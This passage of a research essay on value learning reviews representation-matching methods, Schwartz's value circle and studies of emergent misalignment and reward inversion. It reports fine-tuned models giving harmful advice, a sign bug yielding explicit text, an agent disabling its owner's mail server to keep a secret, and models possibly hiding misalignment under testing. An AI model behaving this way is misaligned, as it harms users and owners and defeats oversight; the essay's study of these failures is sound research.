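Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got the same result with a much simpler method. It sorts each model's sentences into 20 clusters and matches the clusters by solving the quadratic assignment problem for the similarities among them. It repeats this 30 times, uses the matched clusters as landmarks to pair up sentences approximately, and then fits and refines a nearly pure rotation. With 60,000 sentences, it found the right passage 96 to 100 per cent of the time. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. The method had trouble with only one pair of models,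 and using 30 clusters mostly fixed that.

Earlier methods for matching the words of two languages could use word frequencies and words the languages share. Dar points out that whole sentences don't provide these cues. The similarities among a few dozen rough topics were irregular enough to show which topic was which, and the rest of the map could be built from those matches.

### Pictures and words

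A model of pictures and a model of words have less in common. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, took ten kinds of object, averaged the vectors of all the pictures of each kind, and did the same for written descriptions. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to match the ten picture averages to the ten description averages, few enough to find the best match for certain. Random guessing gets one item in ten right on average. Most of the vision models they tried did better. The best, DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone, got 80 per cent of matches right on one collection of pictures and 100 per cent on another with the same ten kinds of object.

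Approximate matches were of little use. In one comparison, the best match scored 0.32 (lower is better) and was entirely correct, while a standard approximate method stopped at 0.55 and got only 38 per cent of the items right. So even when a pattern determines the right match, a learner that can't search well enough may not find it. Even Schnaus and colleagues' improved solver could prove that it had found the best match only for up to about 40 items.

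The larger tests need more caution. Schnaus and colleagues searched for sets of objects that pictures and words arrange alike, and matched those accurately up to about 40 objects. They used the true pairing to choose the sets, so the result shows that such sets exist, but a learner without the pairing could not have picked them. They also compared single pictures with captions using untrained networks, and even raw pixels. Agreement with the captions was weaker, but it still fell steadily as they shuffled the pairing, presumably because pictures of farm animals tend to have green backgrounds. So part of what pictures and words share is quite superficial. The obstacles they list include symmetrical sets, which have several equally good matches. Another is that pictures barely show abstract concepts like "freedom of speech", and most moral concepts are abstract in the same way.

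In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) extended this to large collections of individual pictures and captions. Their method, GeoWarP, starts with clusters, as Dar's does, then alternates between pairing items and adjusting a rotation. They measured error as the share of captions that are closer to a picture than its own caption is. Guessing gives 0.5. GeoWarP averaged 0.154, so about 150 out of 1,000 captions would be closer than the right one. A model trained on 400 million pictures with their captions scored 0.0006, while vec2vec, which translates well between text models, usually scored close to 0.5. When the pictures and captions came from different collections, GeoWarP's error rose to 0.236. GeoWarP tended to get the type of scene and the broad category of object right, but the details wrong.

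A few known pairs helped a great deal. With up to 20 of them, GeoWarP's error was 14 to 28 times smaller than that of the best rival method given the same pairs. Children may learn words in a similar way. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a simulation by Kaarina Aho and colleagues in which a learner paired two new words with two new pictures, using only their similarities to concepts it already knew. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These results support the hope that a short key would be enough to read the encyclopaedia in Linear A.

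Without matched examples, it is hard to tell whether a match has worked. The usual measures of whether two spaces are similar enough require such examples, and Schnaus and colleagues have no reliable substitute. The visitor in the Thai library might likewise find a neat fit between the Thai vocabulary and her own concepts but have no way to check it.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that models with different training represent things similarly because, as neural networks grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It resembles Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, but Huh and colleagues supported it mainly by measuring models. They found that the better a language model was, the more closely its pattern of similarities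 among captions matched a vision model's pattern of similarities among the captioned pictures.

Two 2026 papers cast doubt on the measurements. Sophia Koepke and colleagues found that the trend stopped with newer language models, and that some findings depended strongly on the test procedure. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued that similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated models would score.

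*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) supplies some of the missing comparisons. The study used 1,024 pictures with captions. It compared each picture's ten nearest pictures in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest captions in a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. For unrelated models, the overlap would be about 1 per cent. Between a vision model and a language model, it was at most 14 per cent for Wikipedia images, whose captions are short and noisy, and more than 30 per cent for carefully captioned photographs. It was up to 54 per cent between two vision models and about 50 per cent between two language models.

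The trend that Koepke and colleagues had questioned also reappeared when the captions were detailed and written by people. Language models that did better on a test of general knowledge agreed more with vision models, with a correlation of 0.66. With short machine-written captions, the correlation was only 0.26, too weak to distinguish from chance. Skill at mathematics was not significantly related to agreement with vision models.

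Two models can largely agree about which items are neighbours, yet still give a poor match between individual items. On the carefully captioned photographs, Herbst and colleagues found that separately trained models could agree about neighbours more than CLIP's image and text encoders do. But CLIP, which was trained on matched pictures and captions, is far better at picking out the caption of a particular picture. So separately trained models share a rough layout of the world, but it falls well short of an isomorphism.

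Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a version of the hypothesis in October 2026. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, such as two descriptions of one scene, while a second requirement stops all the vectors from becoming the same. The theorem concerns JEPAs that train separately on pictures, text or anything else. It states that they all learn the same vectors, up to a rotation, if four assumptions hold:

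- the world has a finite number of states, and each picture or text determines exactly one of them;
- pictures and texts pair up the same states, with the same probabilities, as views of each other;
- training finds the best possible solution, as if it had unlimited data;
- that solution is unique up to a rotation.

The proof is short. If every picture determines a state of the world, a rule that assigns vectors to pictures can be rewritten as a rule that assigns vectors to states. The same is true of texts. Once both rules are rewritten this way, the second assumption implies that the two JEPAs are solving the same problem, so they have the same solutions. By the fourth assumption, all of these solutions are rotations of each other. Balestriero and LeCun proved that the fourth assumption holds for one type of JEPA, under a further condition on how the views are paired.

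They acknowledge that none of their experiments meets all the assumptions exactly. Captions leave out most of what a picture contains, so the same caption can fit many different states of the world. Moral descriptions are even less specific, since "he treated her badly" fits an enormous number of different acts.

Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees recovery only up to a rotation, a term that here includes mirror images and the map that sends every vector to its opposite. Balestriero and LeCun also proved that the averages and correlations in unpaired data cannot determine which rotation is correct. Known pairs can, if there are at least as many pairs as the vectors have dimensions and their vectors point in sufficiently different directions. Without pairs, a learner has to rely on finer irregularities in how the vectors are distributed, as GeoWarP does.

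Those irregularities can be enough to match concepts. Balestriero and LeCun ran GeoWarP on a JEPA they had trained on text, and its error fell to 0.018, compared with 0.287 for a network of the same size trained to predict the next word of the same texts. They suggest that the beginning of a document and its continuation share the author's style as well as the subject, so the network uses part of its vectors to represent style. But Qwen3-8B, a much larger language model, also reached 0.018, so ordinary language models can achieve the same error when they are larger.

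The JEPA succeeded with text that was not quite independent of the pictures. Its training requires knowing which texts describe the same scene, and a program wrote most of those texts from images. Part of that program had been trained on captioned pictures. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced the program's descriptions with paraphrases made from text alone, agreement about neighbours dropped from 10.7 to 6 per cent.

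### What a successful match shows

Even if these methods worked perfectly, agreement between two models of human text would show only that both had learned the same thing from text. Because the models share a source, that thing could be how people write rather than what they write about. Agreement with a vision model would be better evidence, but images also depend on people, who chose what to photograph and built cameras that record the light human eyes can see.

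In a February 2026 paper, Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained models share much of their structure, but deny that this shows the models have reached the fundamental structure of reality. The word for "dragon" is close to the words for "serpent" and "monster" in models of both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, yet dragons don't exist. "Good" and "ought" are more disputed. Some philosophers think these words describe nothing, and many who disagree think they describe something that depends on more basic facts. The words could match across languages equally well whichever side is right.

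They also use a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. "Grue" looks artificial beside "green", but in a language that started with "grue" and a matching word "bleen", "green" would need the complicated definition. Every human language might share concepts that would look as odd as "grue" when defined in fundamental terms.

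They suggest that words occur together when people experience the corresponding things together, and that the same is true of pixels and sounds. The shared structure would then reflect the world as humans experience it. They also acknowledge that similar training methods might instead produce similar structure from any data.

A physicist who confused human experience with the structure of the world would be making a serious mistake. The confusion matters less for value learning, because what people value is a fact about people, so human experience is the right source for the pattern. But the same texts also record what people praise and what they are afraid to criticise, and perfect agreement between two models doesn't show whether a developer has found the pattern of what people value or one of these others.

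Ramidi and Scharp think that with a camera, even Bender and Koller's octopus could use shared structure to learn what "coconut" refers to without ever having seen one. It could try different ways of mapping its pictures onto the islanders' words until one fitted. GeoWarP's results make this fairly plausible for coconuts, though not for telling apart two similar kinds of nut. For "fair" or "cruel", the octopus would need something besides pictures to compare the words with.

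### The circle of values

Psychologists have a map of human values that one could use for such a comparison. In 1992 Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). When plotted so that closely related values are near each other, they form a rough circle in that order, with universalism next to self-direction. In surveys from dozens of countries, people who care a lot about one value tend to care about its neighbours on the circle and to care less about the values far from it.

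If the ten values were evenly spaced, the circle would have 20 symmetries, made up of ten rotations (including the one that moves nothing) and ten reflections. The distances would rule out all but 20 of the 3,628,800 ways to label the ten points, but they would not help a learner identify any single value. Of the 20 labellings, one has all ten values right, five have two right, and the other fourteen have none. The average is (10 + 5 × 2)/20 = 1 value in ten, the same as random guessing.

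Some of the wrong labellings are alarming. A half turn swaps power with universalism, achievement with benevolence, and self-direction with security. A learner that made this mistake would know which values conflict but would confuse each value with one that opposes it.

Schwartz's own diagram is less regular. Tradition and conformity share one segment, with tradition further from the centre, which leaves nine segments. If those were equally wide, the only symmetry that moves any value would be the reflection that keeps tradition and conformity in place. It swaps benevolence with security, universalism with power, self-direction with achievement, and stimulation with hedonism. Any difference between the two sides removes this symmetry, such as benevolence being closer to universalism than security is to power.

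Survey results are uneven enough to have differences of this kind, which rule out exact symmetries. Near-symmetries are harder to rule out, because ten values have only 45 distances between them and the estimates of those distances vary between samples and countries. As with the lorry that was 2 from the dog and 2.1 from the cat, a small difference identifies the correct matching only if it is larger than the errors in the estimates.

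Language models reproduce the human arrangement of values only under some conditions. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Naama Rozen and colleagues (2024) gave models a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory and measured the correlations between values in their answers. With ordinary prompts, the correlations did not resemble those found in people. They came much closer when the prompt told the model to answer as someone who cares especially about a particular value. The models have evidently learned how such people answer, perhaps partly from psychology papers, since Schwartz's circle of values is well known and easy to find online. Because Rozen and colleagues already knew which answers belonged to which value, their result, like the early one about colour words, shows that two patterns are similar, not that the pattern alone is enough to identify each value.

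Fixing the meaning of a few terms would remove most of this ambiguity. On an evenly spaced circle, fixing one value leaves 2 of the 20 possible labellings, and fixing a second leaves only one, unless the second is directly opposite the first. Importance ratings would also help, because people in most countries rate benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. A learner that could tell the top of the scale from the bottom could not mistake benevolence for power.

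A proper test would remove the labels from a model's ten values, match them to the values in the human survey using only the distances between values, and compare how well the correct match fits with how well the best wrong match fits. If the two fit almost equally well, the pattern would be rigid in theory but of little use to a learner. The test should also use a model whose training text contained none of Schwartz's work.

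## Evidence on whether good and bad can change places

Value inversion is like a half turn of Schwartz's circle on a larger scale. How likely a learner is to make this mistake depends on how different good and bad look in its data.

### How text separates opposites

The simplest word vectors record which words tend to appear near a given word. Synonyms get similar vectors because writers can substitute one for another, but writers can usually substitute an opposite too, as *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) points out. For example, *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares "the water is hot" with "the water is cold". *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) reports that in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the nearest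 neighbours of "small" include "large" and "big" as well as "tiny" and "little". People can call the same film, dog or decision good or bad, so we should expect moral opposites to be neighbours too.

*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) cites evidence that the problem persists in the vectors of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A language model may still be able to tell opposites apart, since it has to predict what people write after "the bath was too hot, so" and would often be wrong if it treated "hot" and "cold" alike.

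Telling two poles apart is easier than telling which one is positive. *Predicting the Semantic Orientation of Adjectives* (Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown, 1997) describes a program that does these two jobs separately. To sort adjectives into two groups, the program used the fact that "and" usually joins adjectives of the same orientation, positive or negative ("fair and legitimate", "corrupt and brutal"), while "but" usually joins opposites. In 21 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, 82 per cent of the pairs joined by "and" had the same orientation, compared with 31 per cent of those joined by "but". The program put 78 per cent of adjectives in the right group when each had at least two links to others, and 92 per cent when each had at least five.

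At this stage the program could not determine which group was positive. Each link shows only whether two words are alike or opposed, so swapping the groups leaves every link unchanged. If the words form several networks with no links between them, the groups can be swapped in each network separately. The program therefore used word frequency, rather than the links, to label the groups. It labelled the group whose words appeared more often as positive, which was correct in all four tests.

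That rule came from linguistics, not from the newspaper. In many pairs of opposites, one word can serve as the neutral term. "How good is the film?" leaves open whether the film is good, while "How bad is the film?" suggests that it is bad. Linguists had found that the neutral word is almost always the positive one, and Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown had found earlier that the neutral word is the more frequent one about 81 per cent of the time.

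### What the asymmetry shows

Larger studies also find that language leans towards the positive, though they disagree about how. *Positive words carry less information than negative words* (2011) found that the vocabularies of three languages were neutral on average, but that people used the positive words more often. A more frequent word is less surprising and so carries less information. If one word in 1,000 is "good" and one in 4,000 is "bad", "good" carries about 10 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000) and "bad" about 12. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds and colleagues (2014) used people's ratings of 100,000 words from ten languages. They found more positive words than negative ones, and this hardly depended on how often people used the words.

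On either account, positive and negative words are not symmetric, so swapping them exactly would change the pattern. This asymmetry should help a learner match one language to another, especially since Dodds and colleagues found that words keep roughly the same emotional content in translation. The visitor in the Thai library could guess that the more common set of words is the positive one, because she knows that people like to talk about what they enjoy.

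A learner that didn't know how people's writing relates to what they want could tell the poles apart, because one is more common, but it couldn't work out which is good. What is common isn't necessarily good, and in a collection of complaints or court reports the frequency rule might well pick the wrong pole. With that knowledge, a learner could label the poles correctly but might still not act to bring about the good one, and the cases of reversal in trained models mostly concern how the model acts.

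### A reversed sign

In 2019 a programming error reversed good and bad in the training of a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how researchers at OpenAI were training the model to write text that people would rate highly, using a reward learned from raters' choices and a penalty for straying too far from the original model's writing. A bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually produce gibberish, presumably because gibberish also scores badly. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the researchers report that the model was then optimised for low ratings while still writing natural language. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening it had to continue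 was innocent.

The bug implemented the reversed utility scale, in which *a* is negative. The learned reward must have been quite accurate about what the raters disliked, or the model could not have found it so reliably. More ratings would have made the reward more accurate but would not have improved the result. The fault was in how the developers connected the reward to the training, so the episode is not evidence that a system learning from text might swap good and bad.

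### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (trained a little further) GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaves well, on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each request came with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. They then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

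They ran two important controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control suggests that the flaws themselves did not cause the effect, and that it mattered what inserting them unasked implied about the assistant. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, a later model, did give misaligned answers after training on the educational examples if the test questions contained cues from that training.

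Measured rates of misaligned answers vary widely. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates between 17 and 35 per cent, depending on the model and the subject of the training, while other replications have found only a few per cent. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, explain part of the variation. Most studies use no more than a few dozen questions, and the rate changes with the questions, the model that grades the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They tested eight models on 13 sets of training data, using harmless versions of 12 of the sets as controls. Training on the controls had almost no effect, so fine-tuning as such does not cause the misalignment.

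Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which the model received no examples of bad advice, only a higher score when its own answer was wrong. A score contains very little information, so the model had probably learned most of the broader behaviour before this training.

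### Looking inside the models

Wang and colleagues looked for that earlier learning with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature had become much more active in all the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them less common. Several other influential features related to sarcasm. Some models that reason in writing before answering mentioned having a "bad boy" persona.

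Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. This would explain why further fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code almost entirely removed the misaligned answers.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think talk of personas is misleading. They measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal space. The further the question was, the less "evil" the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in different models. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar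 (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made its answers worse.

This is good evidence against a single switch between good and evil. It is also evidence against a complete value inversion, which should affect distant questions as much as near ones.

### Confusing good with bad, or choosing bad

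A model that gives harmful advice might have come to classify that advice as good, or it might still distinguish good advice from harmful advice and tend to give the harmful advice anyway. Similarly, a person might be cruel because they mistake cruelty for kindness or because they knowingly enjoy it, and their victims may not be able to tell which.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad answer. They showed each version a description of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice picked the misaligned system in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. When shown one of their own harmful answers beside an alternative, they recognised their own 88 to 99 per cent of the time. These models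 look like the second case, because they give harmful advice and describe themselves as systems that would.

The versions trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always picked the aligned system, although they also gave many harmful answers. The insecure-code version picked its own answer 97 per cent of the time when that answer was harmless but only 14 per cent of the time when it was harmful. It seems to distinguish the two kinds of answer well enough but to be wrong about which kind it gives. A model that took harm for good would also call itself good, but it should recognise its harmful answers as its own.

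*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a similar link in versions of GPT-4.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is most misaligned, the original models rated themselves 0.04 on average, the misaligned ones 0.53, and the same models after corrective training 0.19. If a model had swapped the words "good" and "bad" along with its behaviour, we would not expect it to rate itself as more misaligned.

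Misalignment also depends on context, which is hard to explain if the model has simply swapped good and bad, because a swap would probably show up in every context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related result without fine-tuning. Harmful answers in a prompt led some models to misbehave more widely when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue, and less so when it presented them as evidence to consult.

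There is also some evidence that the ability to produce harmful text is separate, inside a model, from the ability to recognise harmful requests. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) disabled a small part of several models, which greatly reduced their ability to produce harmful text. The models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it.

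The strongest evidence that a model can confuse good with bad comes from reward models, which learn to predict raters' marks. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) started with a reward model that always scored sound advice above harmful advice in their tests. They trained it on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers with the harmful answer marked as better. It then scored the harmful answer higher in 86 to 97 per cent of pairs on average across seven other subjects, such as law and home repairs. A control model trained to score politer medical answers higher favoured the harmful answer in about 10 per cent of pairs.

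The reward model turns each answer into a vector *h* and scores it by comparing *h* with a fixed direction *w*:

reward = |*w*| |*h*| cos α,

where α is the angle between them. Angles below 90° give positive scores. At first, sound answers were at about 78° on average and harmful ones at about 93°. Both kinds of training squeezed the two groups together, but only the harmful training moved the harmful answers past the sound ones, by a little over 1°. The direction *w* barely moved. So harmful answers ended up on the side where sound answers had been, which is roughly what confusion would look like.

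Two details make this less convincing. First, the vector *h* comes from the last token of the answer. When Puri and Prakash averaged over the whole answer instead, harmful and sound answers were still 22.5° apart, compared with 28.8° before, so the network had probably not lost the distinction. Second, the reward models still scored safe answers higher on a standard safety test, where their accuracy fell by only 7 to 11 percentage points. They had learned to reward one kind of harm, plausible bad advice, across many subjects.

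The evidence favours the view that misaligned language models can still tell good from bad, but it is not conclusive. When Weckauff and colleagues asked their models to rate the harmfulness of answers, every version rated harmless answers too high and harmful ones too low. Partial confusion would produce this, but so would guessing towards the middle of the scale. One could also describe all these models as valuing good and always failing at it, like the anti-rational agent. Each reversal followed a coding error or further training on bad examples. None of these studies found a model that had swapped good with bad after learning from ordinary text alone.

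### An experiment that could decide

A better test would give the model several tasks about the same acts, before and after the harmful fine-tuning. These should be acts by other people, such as keeping a lost wallet, so that the model's description of itself doesn't affect the answers.

| Task | If the model confuses good with bad | If it tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what the act will lead to | No change | No change |
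| Say whether most people would call it wrong | Reversed | No change |
| Advise someone whether to do it | Reversed | Reversed |

The test needs a known case of confusion for comparison. Researchers could create one by fine-tuning another copy of the model on stories that swap "kind" with "cruel", "right" with "wrong", and other such pairs, but leave the events unchanged.

A misaligned model might also give deceptive answers in the second task, so the researchers would have to examine its internal states. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they could find an internal direction that the model uses to separate harmful acts from harmless ones. After the fine-tuning, they could push the model's internal state for a harmless act towards the harmful side and measure whether it recommends the act more or less often. It should recommend the act more often if it classifies harmful acts correctly and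 favours them, and less often if it has confused the two kinds of act and is recommending whatever falls on the harmless side.

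## What the remaining ambiguity would do to a system that learns values

A woman finds a wallet and asks a language model what to do with it. The model writes that returning it would be honest and keeping it would be wrong. Under one of Putnam's permutations these sentences would be about something else, perhaps cherries, but she reads them in their ordinary sense and returns the wallet. So one can reply to the sceptic that the ambiguity is harmless, because readers supply the meanings and reinterpreting the model changes nothing that anybody reads or does.

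This seems right as long as a person reads the model's words and applies them to the world. It fails when the system itself has to apply its concepts to things outside text. A household robot told to lock away anything dangerous has to sort real knives from real spoons without a human reader's help. Software agents are a mixed case. They act by writing commands, and a computer will carry out a command to delete a file whatever "delete" refers to inside the model. This fixes the command's effect but not how that effect relates to what people care about.

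*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It disabled its own mail server, which also left its owner without email, when it could have asked that person to change their password. In a chat, "I will keep your secret" would have been a good answer. The agent seems to have had a workable idea of secrecy but a poor idea of what else its owner would mind losing.

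The reply also applies only to reinterpretations that leave the text unchanged. If a model's concept of harm differs from its readers' in unusual cases, the model will write different things about those cases than they would, and someone may follow its advice.

### Which ambiguities change decisions

Two hypotheses about what people value can both fit all the data and still differ in ways that matter a great deal or not at all.

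| How the readings differ | Example | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| In units or description only | Utility from 0 to 1 or from 20 to 30; rabbits or undetached rabbit parts | None |
| In unfamiliar cases | A son's happiness or his mother's belief that he is happy | None until the two come apart |
| In direction | Any set of values and its inversion | Reversed |

Developers would probably catch inversion first, although it sounds the most alarming, because an inverted system that acts on its values gives the wrong answer in the most ordinary cases. It might hide this if it knew someone was testing it. Readings that differ only in unfamiliar cases pass every test made from familiar ones. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures. More pictures of wolves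 in snow would have raised its score without correcting the mistake.

An ambiguity's place in the table also depends on the system's task. The potential shaping didn't change any of the choices of the woman in the park, but it led to the wrong advice once her discount factor rose. Ambiguity about units is harmless if the system serves one person, but not if it serves two.

### Comparing gains between people

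Suppose a system can do X, which helps only Ann, or Y, which helps only Bo. On the scales it has learned, Ann gains 1 from X and Bo gains 0.6 from Y, so a system that maximises the total chooses X. But Bo's choices fit equally well with a scale on which every number is doubled. On that scale he gains 1.2 from Y, and the system would choose Y. Multiplying Bo's scale by anything above 1/0.6, or about 1.67, changes the decision, and none of Bo's choices is evidence against doing so.

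One could put each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. This makes the scales comparable by decree, and it treats a man who is mildly fussy about lunch as if he had as much at stake as a woman in severe pain. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that avoids the comparison by multiplying people's gains instead of adding them. If the system does X with probability *p* and Y otherwise, Ann's average gain is *p* and Bo's is 0.6(1 − *p*). The product is

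0.6*p*(1 − *p*),

which is largest when *p* is one half. Doubling Bo's scale doubles the product for every *p*, so the best *p* stays the same and the system should toss a coin. It should also toss a coin if X is a better seat on the train for Ann and Y is a dose of insulin for Bo. The rule escapes the ambiguity by ignoring how much each person needs the help, which is what most people would want to know.

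Developers can compare the strength of different people's preferences without noticing. The usual formula for raters' choices treats more consistent choices as a sign of stronger preferences. If developers fit each person's rewards separately and add them up, a person who chooses more consistently gets more weight, even though she may only have been less tired.

Text offers some help, because people often write about whose need is greater, and a learner could adopt the comparisons that most of them agree on. It would then be relying on their judgment of fairness. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that one can't say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom and what is sacrificed. A fully observable system could perform almost perfectly and still benefit one group while disadvantaging another. LaCroix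 concludes that such conflicts are a matter for governance and not for engineering alone. This applies to the choice of Bo's scale, because someone has to make that choice and more data about what Bo chooses won't settle it.

### Acting while two readings remain

Suppose a system clearing out a family's house finds a box of old letters. It is 90 per cent confident that the family wants the space, in which case throwing the letters away is worth 10. If the family treasures the letters, throwing them away is worth −1,000. Moving the box to the attic is worth 1 either way.

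A system that picked the likelier reading and acted on it would throw the letters away. If it averages over both readings instead, the expected value of doing so is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = 9 − 100 = −91,

so the attic, at 1, is much better. Throwing the letters away would become the better choice only if the system's confidence rose above 1,001/1,010, or about 99.1 per cent.

The calculation's weakness is that it adds values from two readings, each with its own arbitrary unit, as Ann's and Bo's scales had. If we divide every value on the second reading by 1,000, it still describes the same preferences, but throwing the letters away is now worth 9 − 0.1 = 8.9 on average and the attic about 0.9, so the system should throw them away. To get a stable answer, it needs two outcomes that both readings value alike. For example, if both agree on how much better a sound roof is for the family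 than a leaking one, that difference fixes a common unit. Readings that differ only in unfamiliar cases usually share many such outcomes.

An exact inversion allows much less protection. If an act is worth *r* on one reading and −*r* on the other, and the system has confidence *p* in the first, the expected value is

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*r* = (2*p* − 1)*r*.

With *p* at 51 per cent and *r* at 1,000, the expected value is 20, so the system should go ahead even though it is nearly as likely to do great harm as great good. Averaging makes a system cautious when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, but with an inversion the two are equal.

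A stricter rule would let the system act only if no reading counts the act as harmful. This would save the letters, but if one reading is the inverse of another, the rule would forbid everything the other counts as helpful, and the system would leave the roof leaking. Developers could have the system ignore readings below some probability, which would still protect the letters with a cut-off of 5 per cent but not with one of 20 per cent.

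Asking is usually better. If the family's answer would settle the matter, the system throws the letters away in 90 per cent of cases and moves them to the attic in the rest, for an average value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. Without asking, it can average at most 1, so it should ask unless the interruption lowers the value by more than 8.1.

The answer to the question has to depend on which reading is right. Both kinds of family would say yes to "Do you want the house tidy?", but only one kind would say yes to "May I throw away this box of letters?" The answers also have to be reliable. If people answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, one yes raises the system's confidence from 90 to 98.8 per cent (0.81/0.82), which is still too low. A second yes raises it to about 99.9 per cent, but only if the second person's mistakes are independent of the first's. If two brothers have both forgotten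 what is in the box, the second brother's yes adds little evidence.

A learner can't resolve an ambiguity by asking people questions if the ambiguity also affects the words of their answers. If it might have the meanings of "yes" and "no" swapped, it needs evidence whose meaning is already fixed, such as seeing a family take a box back out of the bin.

### Concepts before values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that a system must share people's concepts before it can share their values. Their main example is Alice, who wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can be reached only through a building Alice doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she sees the city as it is will conclude that she prefers fast food.

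Rane and colleagues have the observer infer the reward function R together with T̃, the person's own simplified picture of what each action does, instead of assuming that she knows the true effects T. They also give a bound on how much worse a system can do if it ignores the difference:

gap ≤ γR_max / (1 − γ)² × *d*,

where R_max is the size of the largest reward and *d* measures how far T̃ is from T at the point where they differ most. With γ at 0.9 the factor in front of R_max × *d* is 90, and with γ at 0.99 it is 9,900. The same conceptual mistake can therefore cost far more when later rewards count for almost as much as immediate ones.

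They tested the idea in simulated mazes, where blocks stood for buildings and pale squares, or notches, stood for unlocked ones. In the hardest case, the walker preferred a pink goal but didn't realise she could walk through notches, so she reached it in only one maze out of three. The observer that inferred only her rewards assigned a high probability to her preferring the other goal. The observer that also inferred her beliefs about the maze identified her preference correctly. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70 per cent got this case right, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the easier cases.

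The better observer succeeded partly because of the mazes it saw. In one, the walker could reach the pink goal without using a notch, and she went there. If notches had been the only way to the pink goal in all three, "she prefers the other goal" and "she doesn't know about notches" would have explained her routes equally well. Rane and colleagues also knew in advance which feature people might overlook, and they acknowledge that real settings have countless more. Their model helps with one known gap in a person's knowledge, but it doesn't solve the general problem of telling mistakes from unusual values.

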